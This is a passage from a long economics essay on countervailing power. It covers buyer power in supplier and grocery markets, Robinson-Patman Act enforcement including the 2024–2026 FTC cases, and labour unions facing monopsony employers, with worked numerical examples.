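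Collusion threatens a powerful buyer more than a merger does. The buyer can see a merger and toughen its demands in response, but it may not know that a cartel exists. It also rejects many bids anyway, so it is less likely to notice when cartel members lose on purpose. Loertscher and Marx conclude that buyer power makes secret collusion harder to detect and more profitable relative to merging. They note that cartels in disk drives, display panels and car parts harmed buyers as large as Dell, Hewlett-Packard, Microsoft and the major car makers.

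### Size and dependence

When sellers' marginal costs rise with output, a larger buyer may not have a larger bargaining weight or a better outside option. For example, two sellers each produce 30 units at a marginal cost of 20 + q, where q is the seller's output. A small buyer takes 2 units from one of them. If their negotiation fails, the seller avoids costs of about 49 a unit, and the buyer has to get the other seller to expand at a cost of about 51 a unit. They bargain over this narrow range and, with equal weights, settle on 50.

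If the seller loses a large buyer's order for 20 units, it avoids costs that average only 40 a unit, so it would accept a lower price to keep the order. But the buyer would then need to get all 20 units from the other seller, whose cost per unit would climb from 50 to 70 and average 60. The range of acceptable prices therefore widens in both directions, and its midpoint stays at 50. The buyer's size makes each side more dependent on the other but doesn't earn the buyer a discount. To benefit from its size, the buyer would need a source that could fill a large order without a rise in unit cost, such as a supplier with idle capacity or a factory of its own.

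### Investment and innovation

Demirer and Rubens say that they deal only with static effects and take no position on investment or innovation. This is a serious omission, because a firm that expects to share its gains with a strong trading partner has less reason to create them. The balance that maximizes output at today's costs can therefore keep those costs from falling. Suppose that the manufacturer in the worked example could lower its marginal cost from 20 + q to 10 + q. With the weights in exact balance, the joint profit would rise from 1,067 to 1,350, and shoppers would pay 70 instead of 73.3. But the manufacturer gets only a third of the joint profit, so its own gain would be 94. It would turn down an investment that cost 100, even though the joint profit would rise by 283.

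Other effects work in the opposite direction. In the 2019 model, when suppliers facing a powerful buyer merge, their rivals have more reason to invest and new suppliers have more reason to enter, because the buyer discriminates against the merged firm and buys more from others. In the 2022 model, Loertscher and Marx show that if bargaining is fully efficient, firms also invest efficiently, even in improvements that no contract could specify. That result does not extend to bargains in which private information prevents some worthwhile trades, as it does for the supplier and buyer who can gain at most 14.1 of a possible 16.7.

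## Grocery chains and their suppliers

Galbraith's main example of a strong retailer was the Great Atlantic & Pacific Tea Company, or A&P. By 1930 it ran more than 15,000 American grocery stores and was the largest retailer in the world. Its treatment of suppliers is well documented because the government prosecuted it. It is harder to establish whether shoppers gained, and the same is true of Walmart today.

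### How A&P won its discounts

The federal appeals court that reviewed the prosecution in 1949 described how A&P's buyers worked. They wanted a lower price than the supplier gave other grocers, since a discount that everyone received would give A&P no advantage. Suppliers that refused went on an "unsatisfactory list" and lost A&P's orders. A&P also had bakeries, canneries and coffee-roasting plants, so its buyers could credibly threaten that the company would make a product itself.

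A later dispute over milk shows how uncertainty about an order could produce a discount. In 1965 the dairy company Borden supplied more than 200 A&P stores around Chicago. It offered to supply milk under A&P's own label at a price that would save the chain $410,000 a year. A&P invited other bids, and its buyer told Borden that the offer was nowhere near good enough and that another $50,000 would make no difference. Borden, which did not know its rival's bid, doubled the saving to $820,000 and kept the business.

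The government brought its criminal case under the general antitrust law rather than the Robinson-Patman Act, and the case covered both A&P's buying and its selling. Prosecutors argued that A&P extracted preferential discounts and then used them to run stores at little or no profit where it wanted to weaken local rivals. They also objected to a subsidiary that bought produce for A&P while also brokering sales to competing grocers. In 1946 a federal judge convicted the company and several executives of conspiring to restrain and monopolize the food trade, and fined the defendants $175,000. The government then sued to break A&P up, but settled in 1954 when the company agreed to dissolve the produce subsidiary. Morris Adelman, an economist who studied the trial record, thought the government had attacked the hard bargaining that makes markets competitive.

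The economist Roger Noll notes in his essay *"Buyer Power" and Economic Policy* that A&P's contracts typically specified a quantity as well as a price. This avoids the monopsony distortion, because the buyer can pay a lower price without buying less. But if the suppliers are competitive and their costs rise with output, an extra unit still costs the buyer what it did before. The buyer saves on the units that are cheaper to produce, so it has no reason to lower its shelf price and can keep the saving as profit.

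### What the Robinson-Patman Act forbids

Congress passed the Robinson-Patman Act in 1936, when many small shops were failing and their owners blamed the discounts that chains received. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the Act. Section 2(a), its central provision, forbids a seller to charge competing resellers different prices for the same physical goods if the difference may harm competition. Other provisions deal with indirect discounts. The *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Ferguson*, by Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, says that two of these provisions forbid a seller to give one reseller promotional payments or services without making them available to that reseller's competitors. The Act also restricts brokers' commissions paid to a buyer, which A&P had collected on its own purchases, and forbids buyers to knowingly induce an unlawful discount.

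Jones Day's *Robinson–Patman Revival, Limited Roadmap* (2026) explains that, since the Supreme Court's 1948 *Morton Salt* decision, courts may infer harm to competition when a seller charges competing resellers substantially different prices for a significant time. A private plaintiff seeking damages must also prove that it lost sales or profits because of the difference. The seller can defend itself by showing that the favoured customer is cheaper to serve, that it was matching a rival's price in good faith, or that the other customers knew of the discount and could realistically have qualified for it.

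The second defence decided the milk dispute. The FTC charged A&P with inducing Borden's discount, but in 1979 the Supreme Court ruled for A&P because Borden had offered the price in good faith to meet a rival's bid. A buyer can therefore escape liability for a discount it obtained by making the seller fear competition, even when the seller has to guess the competing offer.

### When a discount reaches the shopper

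A retailer passes on a discount only if the discount lowers the cost of each extra unit it sells. Noll finds the most promising conditions for this among makers of branded goods. Suppose that a cereal maker sells 100 boxes at $3 each. Each box costs $2 to make, and the remaining dollar goes towards $100 of fixed costs for advertising and product development. A chain that buys 40 of the boxes offers $2.30 each and will otherwise buy none. The maker accepts, because it then earns $72 towards its fixed costs, rather than $60 from the other 60 boxes alone. An extra box now costs the chain $2.30 instead of $3, so even a chain without competitors would lower its shelf price somewhat.

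The maker cannot survive indefinitely on $72 when its fixed costs are $100. If other makers accept similar terms, some will eventually close, leaving shoppers with fewer products. Noll expects customers of big-box stores to gain from lower prices. Customers of more expensive shops are likely to lose, because those shops would offer fewer products or charge more for them. Counting only the big-box store's cereal price would miss this loss.

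Competition among retailers increases the share of a saving that reaches shoppers (the pass-through rate), provided that all the retailers get the saving. In a standard model, identical chains decide how much to sell and demand is a straight line. If every chain's wholesale price falls by a dollar, the shelf price falls by 50 cents with one chain, 75 cents with three and 90 cents with nine. But if only one chain gets the dollar, the shelf price falls by just 25 cents with three chains and 10 cents with nine. The favoured chain doesn't have to cut its price much to take customers from rivals that still pay the old wholesale price. A&P therefore reduced the benefit to shoppers by insisting on a better price than other grocers got.

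Galbraith thought that a supplier who made concessions to a chain would often have to make some to smaller customers too. If he was right, the larger figures are the better guide. The chain keeps much of the discount as profit if no other customer gets it.

Retailers with more power to obtain discounts may also have less reason to share them. *Countervailing Power and Consumer Prices*, a 1997 paper by Paul Dobson and Michael Waterson, models this conflict. One manufacturer bargains over a simple price per unit with several retailers, who then compete on price. The retailers offer somewhat different shopping experiences, so each can charge a little more than its rivals without losing all its customers. When there are fewer retailers, the manufacturer has fewer other outlets if a negotiation fails, so it concedes a lower wholesale price. But the remaining retailers also face less competition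 and take a larger markup.

In their model, shelf prices fall only when shoppers regard the retailers as very close substitutes. Even a few retailers then compete hard enough to keep their markup small, so the lower wholesale price has the larger effect on shelf prices. *Countervailing Power* (Alexander, 2020), a paper for the American Antitrust Institute, notes a second condition, which is that the manufacturer must not impose restrictions on the retailers along with the price.

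Gaudin (2017), in *Vertical Bargaining and Retail Competition*, asked how far such results depend on the demand curve assumed. His model has one manufacturer with a constant unit cost and several retailers whose only cost is the wholesale price. As in Dobson and Waterson's work, the manufacturer and retailers negotiate a simple price per unit, which leaves room for double marginalization. Gaudin defends this assumption partly by arguing that retailers may order weekly but negotiate with manufacturers only once a year, so they fix the price long before they know the quantities.

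He found that a fall in the number of retailers can lower the wholesale price only if the pass-through rate rises with the wholesale price. Retailers charge more at any given wholesale price after losing a competitor. A rising pass-through rate amplifies this increase, and the manufacturer could lose many sales, so it lowers its own price to limit the loss. If the rate instead falls as the wholesale price rises, the manufacturer can raise its price and lose few sales.

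In the simplest case, the manufacturer sets the wholesale price. Suppose its cost is 20 a unit and the shelf price is 100 − q when the retailers sell q units in total. Pass-through is constant with this straight-line demand. If two retailers merge into one, the wholesale price stays at 60 and the shelf price rises from 73.3 to 80. If the shelf price is instead 100 − q − q²/20, pass-through rises with the wholesale price. The merger then makes the retailer a stronger buyer in Galbraith's sense, because the wholesale price falls slightly, from 67.3 to 66.9, but the shelf price still rises from 80.6 to 85.8.

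Gaudin concluded that countervailing power appears under many kinds of demand but generally does not make up for the loss of retail competition. In a 1953 passage that Gaudin quotes, Whitney argued that an organization big enough to force down its suppliers' prices may also be big enough to exploit its customers.

The conflict is weaker when retailers combine across separate local markets. A chain formed from supermarkets in Ohio and Oregon buys more from its suppliers, but shoppers in each state still have as many shops to choose from. Gaudin cites other economists' work on such mergers but notes that it gives competition authorities little help when the merging chains are rivals. Alexander reports similar conditions from a 2019 study by David Dranove and colleagues. For a merger of intermediaries to lower consumer prices, competition must be weak among suppliers and strong among sellers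 to the public. The merging firms must not be close competitors, and customers who would switch between them must not regard other firms as close alternatives. Dranove and colleagues thought few markets would meet all of these conditions.

### What happens to small shops

*Dominant Retailers and the Countervailing Power Hypothesis* (Zhiqi Chen, 2003) proposes a different way for shoppers to gain from a chain's power. In its model, a manufacturer sells through one dominant chain and many small shops that have no influence on the retail price. The manufacturer and the chain agree on terms that maximize their joint profit, and the chain's power determines how they divide it. When the chain takes a larger share, the manufacturer has more reason to sell through the small shops, so it lowers their wholesale price. The shops then sell more, and the chain has to cut its shelf price to compete.

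In Chen's model, shoppers benefit because the chain's power leads the manufacturer to help the small shops that compete with the chain. Without those shops, shoppers don't get this benefit, and a stronger chain only takes more of the profit, as Stigler said. Even with them, the total gain from trade can fall, because sales move to shops that may have higher costs than the chain. Alexander quotes Chen's summary that the model "shows the importance of competition and the limitation of countervailing power".

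Many independent grocers believe that the opposite happens. In the "waterbed effect", a large buyer's discount raises the price that small buyers pay, as pressing down one side of a waterbed raises the other. People often say that suppliers must recover elsewhere what they lose to the chain, and Mark Meador, an FTC commissioner, has argued that they do. RealClearMarkets' *'Price Discrimination' Is What Enables Lower Prices In the First Place* (2025) calls this highly unlikely and suggests instead that small shops don't qualify for discounts given for large orders.

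The simple explanation is weak. If a supplier could profit by charging small shops more, it would have done so before the chain demanded a discount. Losing money on one customer does not make another willing to pay more. The waterbed effect can occur only if the chain's discount changes what small shops can do when they refuse the supplier's price.

*Buyer Power and the "Waterbed Effect"* (Inderst and Valletti, 2011) shows how a large chain's lower supply prices can lead to higher ones for small shops. Suppose any retailer can switch to another supplier that charges $10 a case, but must spend $500 a year to arrange the deliveries. A shop that needs 1,000 cases a year would pay its present supplier up to $10.50 a case rather than switch, while a chain that needs a million would pay hardly more than $10. The chain uses its lower costs to cut shelf prices and takes half of the shop's customers.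 The shop now needs only 500 cases, so switching would cost it $11 a case, and its supplier can raise the price to $11. The shop may then lose even more customers.

A second possible cause is that hard bargaining by the chain drives some manufacturers out of business, as in the cereal example. Small shops would then have fewer sellers to choose from and might pay more.

Small shops could pay more than chains even if neither process were at work. A chain may be cheaper to serve, and a small shop might have paid the same high price if the chain had never existed. Testing for either process means comparing what the small shop pays with what it would otherwise have paid, which nobody observes. Britain's Competition Commission looked for the waterbed effect in a grocery retailing inquiry that ended in 2008. It found that large retailers bought more cheaply, but it did not find enough evidence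 to attribute the higher prices small shops paid to the effect. The argument is coherent, but there is little evidence that it describes the grocery trade.

### Prices after a large retailer arrives

There are more studies of shelf prices. In *Selling a Cheaper Mousetrap* (2005), Emek Basker studied the prices of ten ordinary products in 165 American cities from 1982 to 2002, as Walmart opened stores in many of them. Because Walmart might choose to open in cities where prices were already changing, she used its planned opening dates to separate the effect of its arrival from other causes. Average prices of several products, such as shampoo, toothpaste and laundry detergent, fell by 1.5 to 3 per cent in the short run and by up to about four times as much in the long run.

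Walmart's effect on its competitors' prices was more modest in groceries. In *The Evolving Food Chain* (2009), Basker and Michael Noel compared the prices of 24 items at individual stores. Walmart charged about 10 per cent less than its competitors. Competitors cut their prices by only 1 to 1.2 per cent on average after a Walmart Supercenter, a large store that sells groceries as well as general goods, opened nearby. The three largest supermarket chains cut theirs by less than half as much.

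In a more recent study, *The Competitive Effects of Entry* (2020), Peter Arcidiacono, Paul Ellickson and colleagues combined weekly supermarket sales records with the locations and opening dates of Supercenters. They found that a Supercenter opening within a mile of a supermarket reduced the supermarket's revenue by 16 per cent but did not change its prices, even over a long period. Supermarkets near Walmart stores did charge less than those elsewhere, but the researchers found that Walmart's arrival had not caused the difference.

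Together, the two grocery studies suggest that most of the benefit goes to people who shop at Walmart. They provide little evidence of how much of Walmart's 10 per cent advantage comes from bargaining, because neither has data on what Walmart paid its suppliers, and efficient warehouses and transport also lower its costs. The studies are also a poor test of the waterbed effect because they compare places that gained a Supercenter with places that did not. If Walmart's national discounts led suppliers to charge other stores more throughout the country, prices would rise in both groups and the comparison would not show the increase.

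French retailers provided a better test of buyer power alone. In 2014 several rival supermarket groups formed alliances to negotiate jointly with manufacturers but continued to set their shelf prices separately, so their buyer power could increase without a merger of their shops. In *Buyer Alliances in Vertically Related Markets*, Hugo Molina used records of household bottled water purchases from before and after the alliances formed, and a model of bargaining between manufacturers and retailers. He estimated that the alliances reduced shelf prices by roughly 7 per cent.

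This is the clearest support for Galbraith's retail case, because the retailers gained bargaining strength while remaining competitors. The study covers one product, and Molina inferred the wholesale prices from his model rather than observing them. The result also depends on the alliances making the retailers better negotiators, not just larger ones. He found that shelf prices would have risen without that improvement.

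### The dispute over enforcing the Act since 2024

The FTC stopped bringing Robinson-Patman cases after 2000. Officials had come to think that the Act conflicted with protecting consumers, as Legal 500's *FTC Settles With Southern Glazer's And Closes Gildan Investigation* (2026) explains. Critics, including the Justice Department in a 1977 report, had long argued that price differences often benefit consumers. In December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration, the FTC began using the Act again when it sued Southern Glazer's Wine and Spirits, which distributes one in three bottles of wine and spirits in the United States.

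The FTC alleged that Southern Glazer's gave large chains discounts far greater than any savings in the cost of serving them, and that the resulting loss of competition reduced consumers' choice and raised prices. According to National Law Review's *FTC Settles First Federal Price Discrimination Case in Decades*, the FTC alleged in its complaint that small shops paid 12 to 67 per cent more than chains in the same area. Southern Glazer's replied that officials of both parties had not enforced the Act for decades because they feared enforcement would raise consumer prices.

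Each side has a plausible account of what a supplier would do if it had to treat its customers alike. Suppose a chain buys half of a supplier's output. A 10-cent discount for the chain alone costs the supplier an average of 5 cents per unit. Giving everyone the same discount would cost it the full 10 cents, so it would resist more strongly, and the chain's shoppers might pay more. But any discount the supplier still gave would reach all competing shops, and competition would push them to pass more of it on to shoppers. Which effect is larger depends on how much the chain's bargaining would weaken. Neither the complaint nor Southern's reply establishes this.

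In January 2025 the FTC also sued PepsiCo under the provisions on promotional payments and services. The favoured buyer was Walmart, which was publicly named when a court unsealed the complaint in December 2025. According to The Independent's *Pepsi and Walmart named as conspirators in price-fixing lawsuit*, the FTC alleged that PepsiCo used special discounts to maintain a "price gap" that kept Walmart cheaper than its competitors, and that it raised other retailers' wholesale prices. PepsiCo denied wrongdoing.

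This is a more serious accusation than the waterbed effect, which needs no agreement between the supplier and the chain. If the allegation is true, PepsiCo colluded with Walmart, the buyer whose bargaining was supposed to restrain it, to keep other shops' prices high. The National Grocers Association, which represents independent supermarkets, said in *NGA Statement on Unsealed FTC Complaint* (2025) that the complaint confirmed long-standing concerns that chains were getting terms other shops could not.

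Under new leadership, the FTC voted 3–0 in May 2025 to drop the PepsiCo case, so no court decided whether its allegations were true. This was the only federal case directly about the largest grocery buyer's bargaining power. Ferguson (2025), in *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson*, said the previous leadership had rushed to file the suit after losing the election. Meador (2025), in *In the Matter of Non-Alcoholic Beverages Price Discrimination Investigation*, agreed with the dismissal but maintained that the FTC should enforce the Act where consumers clearly suffer.

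The Southern case continued. Ferguson had voted against bringing it, but instead of dropping the case he had his staff investigate the evidence, and in April 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss it. On 2 October 2026 the FTC and Southern filed a proposed settlement. ABC News' *FTC settles with Southern Glazer's* (2026) reports that the settlement covers sales in 26 states, down from 33 in the original complaint, because investigators could not show discrimination in the other seven. Southern admitted no wrongdoing and said it did not expect to change its pricing practices materially.

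For six years, an independent monitor will compare the prices small retailers pay Southern with those paid for the same product by nearby stores of its five largest chain customers in each state. According to Mondaq's *FTC's Proposed Southern Settlement Offers Insights Into Its RPA Enforcement Approach*, the permitted difference is an allowance for the higher cost of serving small shops, plus 2.5 per cent of the chain's price and any difference in support from the manufacturer. For example, Southern can charge a small shop up to $21.50 for a bottle that a nearby chain store buys for $20, if the cost allowance is $1 and the manufacturer supports both equally. When larger differences add up to more than $5,000 for one retailer in a year, Southern can avoid a violation by paying that retailer one and a half times the difference. The payment rises to twice the difference if the FTC has to sue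 and wins.

The investigation produced little support for the waterbed effect in this market. According to National Law Review, Ferguson considered the evidence seriously weak and thought it showed only modest measurable harm. He also said the FTC had no evidence that the chains were powerful enough to make suppliers charge the chains' competitors more. That finding has limited relevance to food, because the chains were buying from a distributor in a heavily regulated trade.

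Independent grocers want the FTC to investigate the food industry directly. Retail Insight Network's *US grocers urge regulators to act on buyer power in food retail* describes a letter of 20 January 2026 in which their association urged the FTC and the Justice Department to act against preferential terms for large buyers. According to Abasto's *NGA*, the association claimed that such terms raise other shops' costs and contribute directly to higher food prices. The association represents businesses that account for about a third of American grocery sales and would benefit from enforcement, so its claim needs independent evidence.

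Lawyers disagree about what the FTC will do next. Dechert's *FTC Secures First Robinson-Patman Act Enforcement Action In A Generation* (2026) emphasizes that Ferguson still regards the Act as good law and prefers cases involving buyers with market power, while Meador favours inquiries into food and groceries. K&L Gates's *Has The FTC's Robinson-Patman Act Enforcement Party Ended?* (2026) said in December that the agency was more likely winding down old litigation than starting a wider campaign. Both commissioners have said they would not have brought the Southern case.

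Private suits continue, although they are hard to win. A group of California convenience stores accused PepsiCo and its snack division, Frito-Lay, of charging them more than national chains. Legal Reader's *Judge Blocks Snack Pricing Class Case* reports that the judge refused to let them sue as a class because proving discrimination would require examining thousands of individual sales. The stores revised their complaint, and in April 2026 the companies asked the court to dismiss it, arguing that it still did not directly compare specific prices (Perlman, 2026, *Pepsi And Frito-Lay Want Chip-Pricing Claims Tossed*).

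Consumers have also sued. One class action accuses PepsiCo and Walmart of raising the price of Pepsi at every other retailer for more than a decade. Walmart told reporters in response that it negotiates on its customers' behalf. This is Galbraith's argument that chains protect consumers by bargaining for them, but the plaintiffs claim that people who shop elsewhere pay for that protection through higher prices. *Did Walmart Use Market Power to Rig Battery Prices?* (Facundo, 2026) describes similar suits against Walmart and the battery maker Energizer.

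## Labour unions and large employers

Galbraith held that the United Steelworkers came into existence because of the steel companies' power, which the companies had used to impose the twelve-hour day. The dates do not fit this account well. For more than forty years, the companies used their power to prevent a strong union. Carnegie Steel broke the union at its Homestead works in Pennsylvania in 1892, and the industry defeated a national strike of some 350,000 men that began in 1919. United States Steel, the largest producer, gave up the twelve-hour day in 1923 under pressure from President Harding and the churches, but did not recognize a steelworkers' union until 1937.

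### What the Wagner Act changed

By the usual historical estimates, American union membership fell from about five million in 1920 to under three million in 1933, although large corporations had hardly weakened. By 1945 membership had reached about fourteen million, roughly a third of nonfarm workers.

Congress passed the National Labor Relations Act, also called the Wagner Act, in 1935. The Act gave most private employees the right to organize and forbade employers to fire them for organizing. It also required employers to bargain with any union that a majority of their workers had chosen, and set up a federal board to run elections and hear complaints. *Unions and Collective Bargaining* (Alderman and Blair, 2024) explains that Congress acted because an individual employee usually has no bargaining power and faces an all-or-nothing offer.

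A law against dismissing workers who lead union campaigns could matter because those workers bear the risk while the whole workforce benefits. Suppose a union would be worth $1,000 to each of 500 workers, and ten of them would have to lead the campaign for it. Each leader has a one-in-five chance of losing a job, at a cost of $20,000, so leading costs $4,000 on average. The campaign would bring the workforce $500,000 at a cost of $40,000, but each leader would gain only $1,000 and so would do better to let somebody else take the risk. A more powerful employer may give workers more to gain from a union and also make dismissal more likely. The law lowers the expected cost of leading a campaign even if the employer's power over wages stays the same.

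The National Labor Relations Act was only part of the reason large employers recognised unions. Strikers occupied General Motors plants in Flint, Michigan, for six weeks and won recognition in February 1937, and United States Steel signed with its union in March. The Supreme Court did not uphold the Act until April, so both companies gave in without knowing whether it would survive. Government still helped the strikers in Flint, because Michigan's governor declined to use troops to clear the plants. The smaller steel companies defeated a strike that summer and signed only in the early 1940s, when the labour board had ruled against them and war orders were filling their mills.

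Farm workers and teachers are a better test, because the Act covered neither. Galbraith attributed the absence of farm unions to farmers' lack of market power, but his explanation leaves out this legal exclusion. Even in California, where large growers had power over their workers, most attempts to organize failed. The state gave farm workers their own bargaining law in 1975.

Local government has long been the main employer of teachers almost everywhere in the United States, so its power over them has varied much less than labour law has. Pennsylvania gave public employees the right to bargain collectively in 1970, and a union now represents the teachers in every regular school district there. North Carolina sets a base salary schedule for the whole state, which makes it a more powerful employer than any single district, but state law voids union contracts with public bodies. If employers'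 power were enough to generate countervailing power, North Carolina's teachers should have one of the strongest unions in the country.

Employers' power seems to have given workers the motive to organize, while the law and the conduct of officials strongly influenced whether they succeeded. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Rethinking collective action and U.S. labor laws in a monopsonistic economy* describes a model built on this idea. In the model, workers respond to a monopsonist with collective action, and what they achieve depends on support from government and the courts.

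### From a third of workers to a tenth

Union membership stayed at around a third of workers into the mid-1950s and then declined for decades. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members* (2026), 20.1 per cent of wage and salary workers belonged to a union in 1983, the first year with comparable figures, and 10.0 per cent did in 2025. The number of members fell from 17.7 million to 14.7 million while the workforce grew. In 2025, 5.9 per cent of private-sector workers were members, compared with 32.9 per cent of public employees, and about half of all union members now work for government.

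The current pattern partly supports Galbraith. Utilities, which are often local monopolies, had the highest private-sector unionisation rate, at 17.8 per cent, while agriculture had 1.6 per cent. But the rate in finance, an industry with many very large firms, was 0.8 per cent. Walmart, the country's largest private employer, has no union in its American stores.

The evidence does not suggest that employers lost their power over wages. If they had, Galbraith's theory would predict the decline of unions, because workers would have had less to defend themselves against. *Monopsony Power in the Labor Market* (Azar and Marinescu, 2024) reviews recent research showing that employers with market power can pay wages substantially below what workers add to revenue. *Monopsony in the US Labor Market* (Yeh, Macaluso and Hershbein, 2022) estimates that workers at the average American manufacturing plant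 earned 65 cents of each extra dollar they brought in. It also finds that the gap between what workers brought in and what they earned narrowed from the late 1970s to the early 2000s, then widened sharply.

Economists disagree about whether employers' power has grown or declined across the whole economy. *Monopsony Power and the Transmission of Monetary Policy* (Bardóczy, Bornstein and Salgado, 2026) uses a model in which it has declined since the 1980s. If that is right, union membership may have fallen partly because workers needed unions less. In manufacturing, however, membership kept falling after the early 2000s, when the estimated gap between pay and output was growing.

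Power over workers now looks less confined to giant corporations than Galbraith suggested. *Monopsony Makes it Big* (Caldwell, Dube and Naidu, 2026) distinguishes three sources of this power: workers may have few employers to choose from, may find it slow and difficult to look for another job, or may prefer one employer for reasons such as its location. A small restaurant can therefore have some power over its staff. Its workers may have reason to organize, but a union would have to negotiate thousands of separate contracts to cover workplaces like theirs.

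### Why membership fell

The shift from manufacturing to services explains part of the decline in union membership, since services had fewer unions to begin with, but it cannot explain most of it. Membership also fell within manufacturing, from more than a quarter of workers in 1983 to less than a tenth, and within construction, from more than a quarter to about a tenth.

Construction also counts against the view that trade was the main cause of union decline, because finished buildings are not imported. Trade did hurt unions in cars and steel, and its effect there exposes an ambiguity in Galbraith's argument. He gave two reasons for workers to organize: to protect themselves from a strong employer and to share in what it earned from its market power over customers. Foreign competition reduces those earnings without giving workers in a factory town anywhere else to work, so they still need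 protection, but a union can win less for them.

*Accounting for the Decline of Unions in the Private Sector* (Farber and Western, 2001) attributes most of the fall in the unionization rate between 1973 and 1998 to employment growing faster in non-union workplaces than in union ones. If 30 in every 100 workers belong to a union, and unionized jobs shrink by 2 per cent a year while other jobs grow by 3 per cent, membership will be below 14 per cent after twenty years, even if no workplace votes its union out. To maintain their share of workers, unions would have to keep organizing new workplaces, which employers have become good at preventing.

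When meat cutters at a Walmart store in Texas voted for a union in 2000, the company announced within weeks that it would switch to pre-packaged meat at about 180 stores, including theirs. Walmart said it had already planned the change. *Unlawful* (2019), a report from the Economic Policy Institute, which has close ties to unions, found that about a fifth of union election campaigns involved a charge that the employer had illegally fired a worker. A charge is not proof, but even when the labour board upholds one, the penalty is mild. The employer normally has to offer the job back and pay the lost wages, minus what the worker earned elsewhere, but pays no fine.

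Workers' preferences do not seem to explain the decline. In a 2017 survey by Thomas Kochan and colleagues, nearly half of non-union workers said they would vote for a union, compared with about a third in surveys from 1977 and 1995. But answering a survey is much easier than leading a campaign, so the figure probably overstates how many would act.

Union membership in Canada was similar to that in the United States in the early 1960s, and the two countries have since gone through much the same changes in trade, technology and services. Unions still cover about 30 per cent of Canadian workers. Several provinces let a union win recognition by signing up enough workers, without an election in which the employer can campaign against it. Private-sector unions have declined in Canada too, so some of the American decline probably has causes common to both countries. But the decline was larger in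 the United States, which suggests that law and employer resistance matter a good deal.

Workers can also leave others to pay for a union after it has won. Congress amended the Wagner Act in 1947 to let states forbid contracts that require every worker to contribute, and about half the states now do. The union must still represent everyone in the bargaining unit. In 2025, 1.8 million of the 16.5 million workers represented by unions reported that they were not members. Nonpayment costs existing unions money, but the larger obstacle is getting workers to take risks before a union exists.

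### How a union can raise both pay and employment

A higher wage normally leads an employer to hire fewer people, but it can lead a monopsonist to hire more. Suppose a mill is the only employer in a town. To attract L workers, it has to pay an hourly wage of 10 + 0.1L dollars, because people with better alternatives will only work there for higher pay. An additional worker adds 40 − 0.1L dollars an hour to its revenue.

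If many employers competed for these workers, they would hire 150 of them at $25 an hour, the point where the wage equals the revenue the last worker adds. The mill stops at 100 workers and $20 an hour. To hire one more, it would have to raise everyone's pay slightly, which brings the cost of the extra worker to about $30 an hour, roughly the revenue that worker would add.

Now suppose a union negotiates a single wage of $22 and the mill decides how many people to hire. The mill can now add a worker for $22 without raising everyone else's pay, so it hires all 120 people willing to work at that wage.

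| Hourly wage | People willing to work | People the mill hires |
|---|---|---|
| $20 (mill decides) | 100 | 100 |
| $22 | 120 | 120 |
| $25 | 150 | 150 |
| $28 | 180 | 120 |
| $30 | 200 | 100 |
| $33 | 230 | 70 |

Each wage increase up to $25 brings more people into work. Above $25, the number of jobs falls because the last workers would cost the mill more than they add to its revenue. Between $25 and $30 there are still more jobs than there would be without a union, and above $30 there are fewer. At $28, some of the 180 people who want to work at the mill cannot get a job there.

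If a powerful union wants to maximize the total amount its employed members earn above what they would otherwise work for, it should demand $30 an hour, not $25. The mill then employs 100 people, the same number as when it set the wage itself. Each of them earns $10 an hour more at the mill's expense, but the town is still 50 jobs short. As with a large seller and a large buyer, neither side wants to settle at the best balance, which here is $25.

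The gap between pay and output can overstate how much workers would gain if the employer lost its power. At the mill, the last worker adds $30 and earns $20. Azar and Marinescu define the markdown as this $10 gap divided by the wage, or 50 per cent. But the wage under competition would be $25, only 25 per cent higher, because each extra worker adds less as the mill grows.

### Teachers in Pennsylvania

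In *Oligopsony and Collective Bargaining*, Angerhofer, Collard-Wexler and Weinberg (2025) measured how close unions of public-school teachers in Pennsylvania come to the best wage. An oligopsony is a market with a few buyers, here the school districts in one area. As in the mill example, a district cannot raise pay for the next recruit alone, because it pays all its teachers on a single schedule based on experience and qualifications. Also as in that example, the union contract sets pay but lets the district decide how many teachers to employ.

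The researchers combined payroll records with home addresses to estimate how readily teachers change jobs for better pay or a shorter commute. They used spending records to estimate how many fewer teachers a district hires when teachers cost more. They then worked out the bargaining weight that would produce each district's actual wage, assuming that every district and union took the results of other negotiations as given. They used these estimates to calculate what would happen if districts set pay on their own, and what an ideal planner would choose.

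| | Average wage | Teachers employed |
|---|---|---|
| Districts set pay | $52,329 | 112,201 |
| Ideal planner | $56,042 | 113,237 |
| Collective bargaining | $56,978 | 107,292 |

Without unions, districts would pay teachers about 7 per cent less than a social planner would, but employ only 1 per cent fewer of them. Few teachers leave the profession over pay, so the districts' power mostly transfers money from teachers to schools. Collective bargaining brings the average wage back to about the planner's level but reduces employment by 5 per cent, a larger loss than the districts would have caused alone.

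The estimate of how far unions push wages above the ideal has changed. Elsewhere in the 2025 draft, the researchers put the negotiated wage at $55,904, slightly below the planner's, and concluded that the unions' bargaining power was almost ideal. In a revised version, Angerhofer and colleagues (2026) put negotiated wages 8 per cent above the ideal, which is about as far above it as the districts would set them below it.

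Bargaining in one district also affects teachers' pay in neighbouring districts. When a union wins a high wage, its district hires fewer teachers, and those it turns away look for work nearby. Neighbouring districts can then fill their posts at lower wages. In the 2026 version, 28 per cent of districts pay less when public schools are unionized than they would if none were. Charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run and rarely have unions, are especially likely to pay less. The 2025 draft implies that all of them would pay more if the other schools had no unions.

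These results come from a model, since nobody has observed Pennsylvania without teachers' unions. Each district in the model has a fixed budget, so raising pay means employing fewer teachers or cutting other spending. A union could avoid some of these cuts by persuading taxpayers to increase the budget. Angerhofer and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Caroline Hoxby in which spending per pupil rose after teachers unionized. They also cite a 2009 study in which Michael Lovenheim compared districts in three Midwestern states before and after union elections. He found no effect on pay and a small increase in employment, which is hard to reconcile with a large loss of jobs.

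A legal minimum wage can also restrain a powerful employer. In Erie County, the model predicts that a floor of $45,000 would raise average pay by 12 per cent compared with letting districts set pay freely, with almost no change in the number of teachers. Collective bargaining would raise pay by 26 per cent and reduce employment by 6 per cent. For a minimum wage, the government must know roughly where to set the floor, whereas a union can negotiate district by district.

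Competition among the districts protects teachers too. In a preliminary calculation, the researchers estimated that a state would pay about $35,000 if it set one wage for all schools and minimized its costs without leaving any district worse off. The actual average was about $54,000. Teachers would need a union much more than they do now if they faced a single state employer.

### Builders, mergers and concentrated employers

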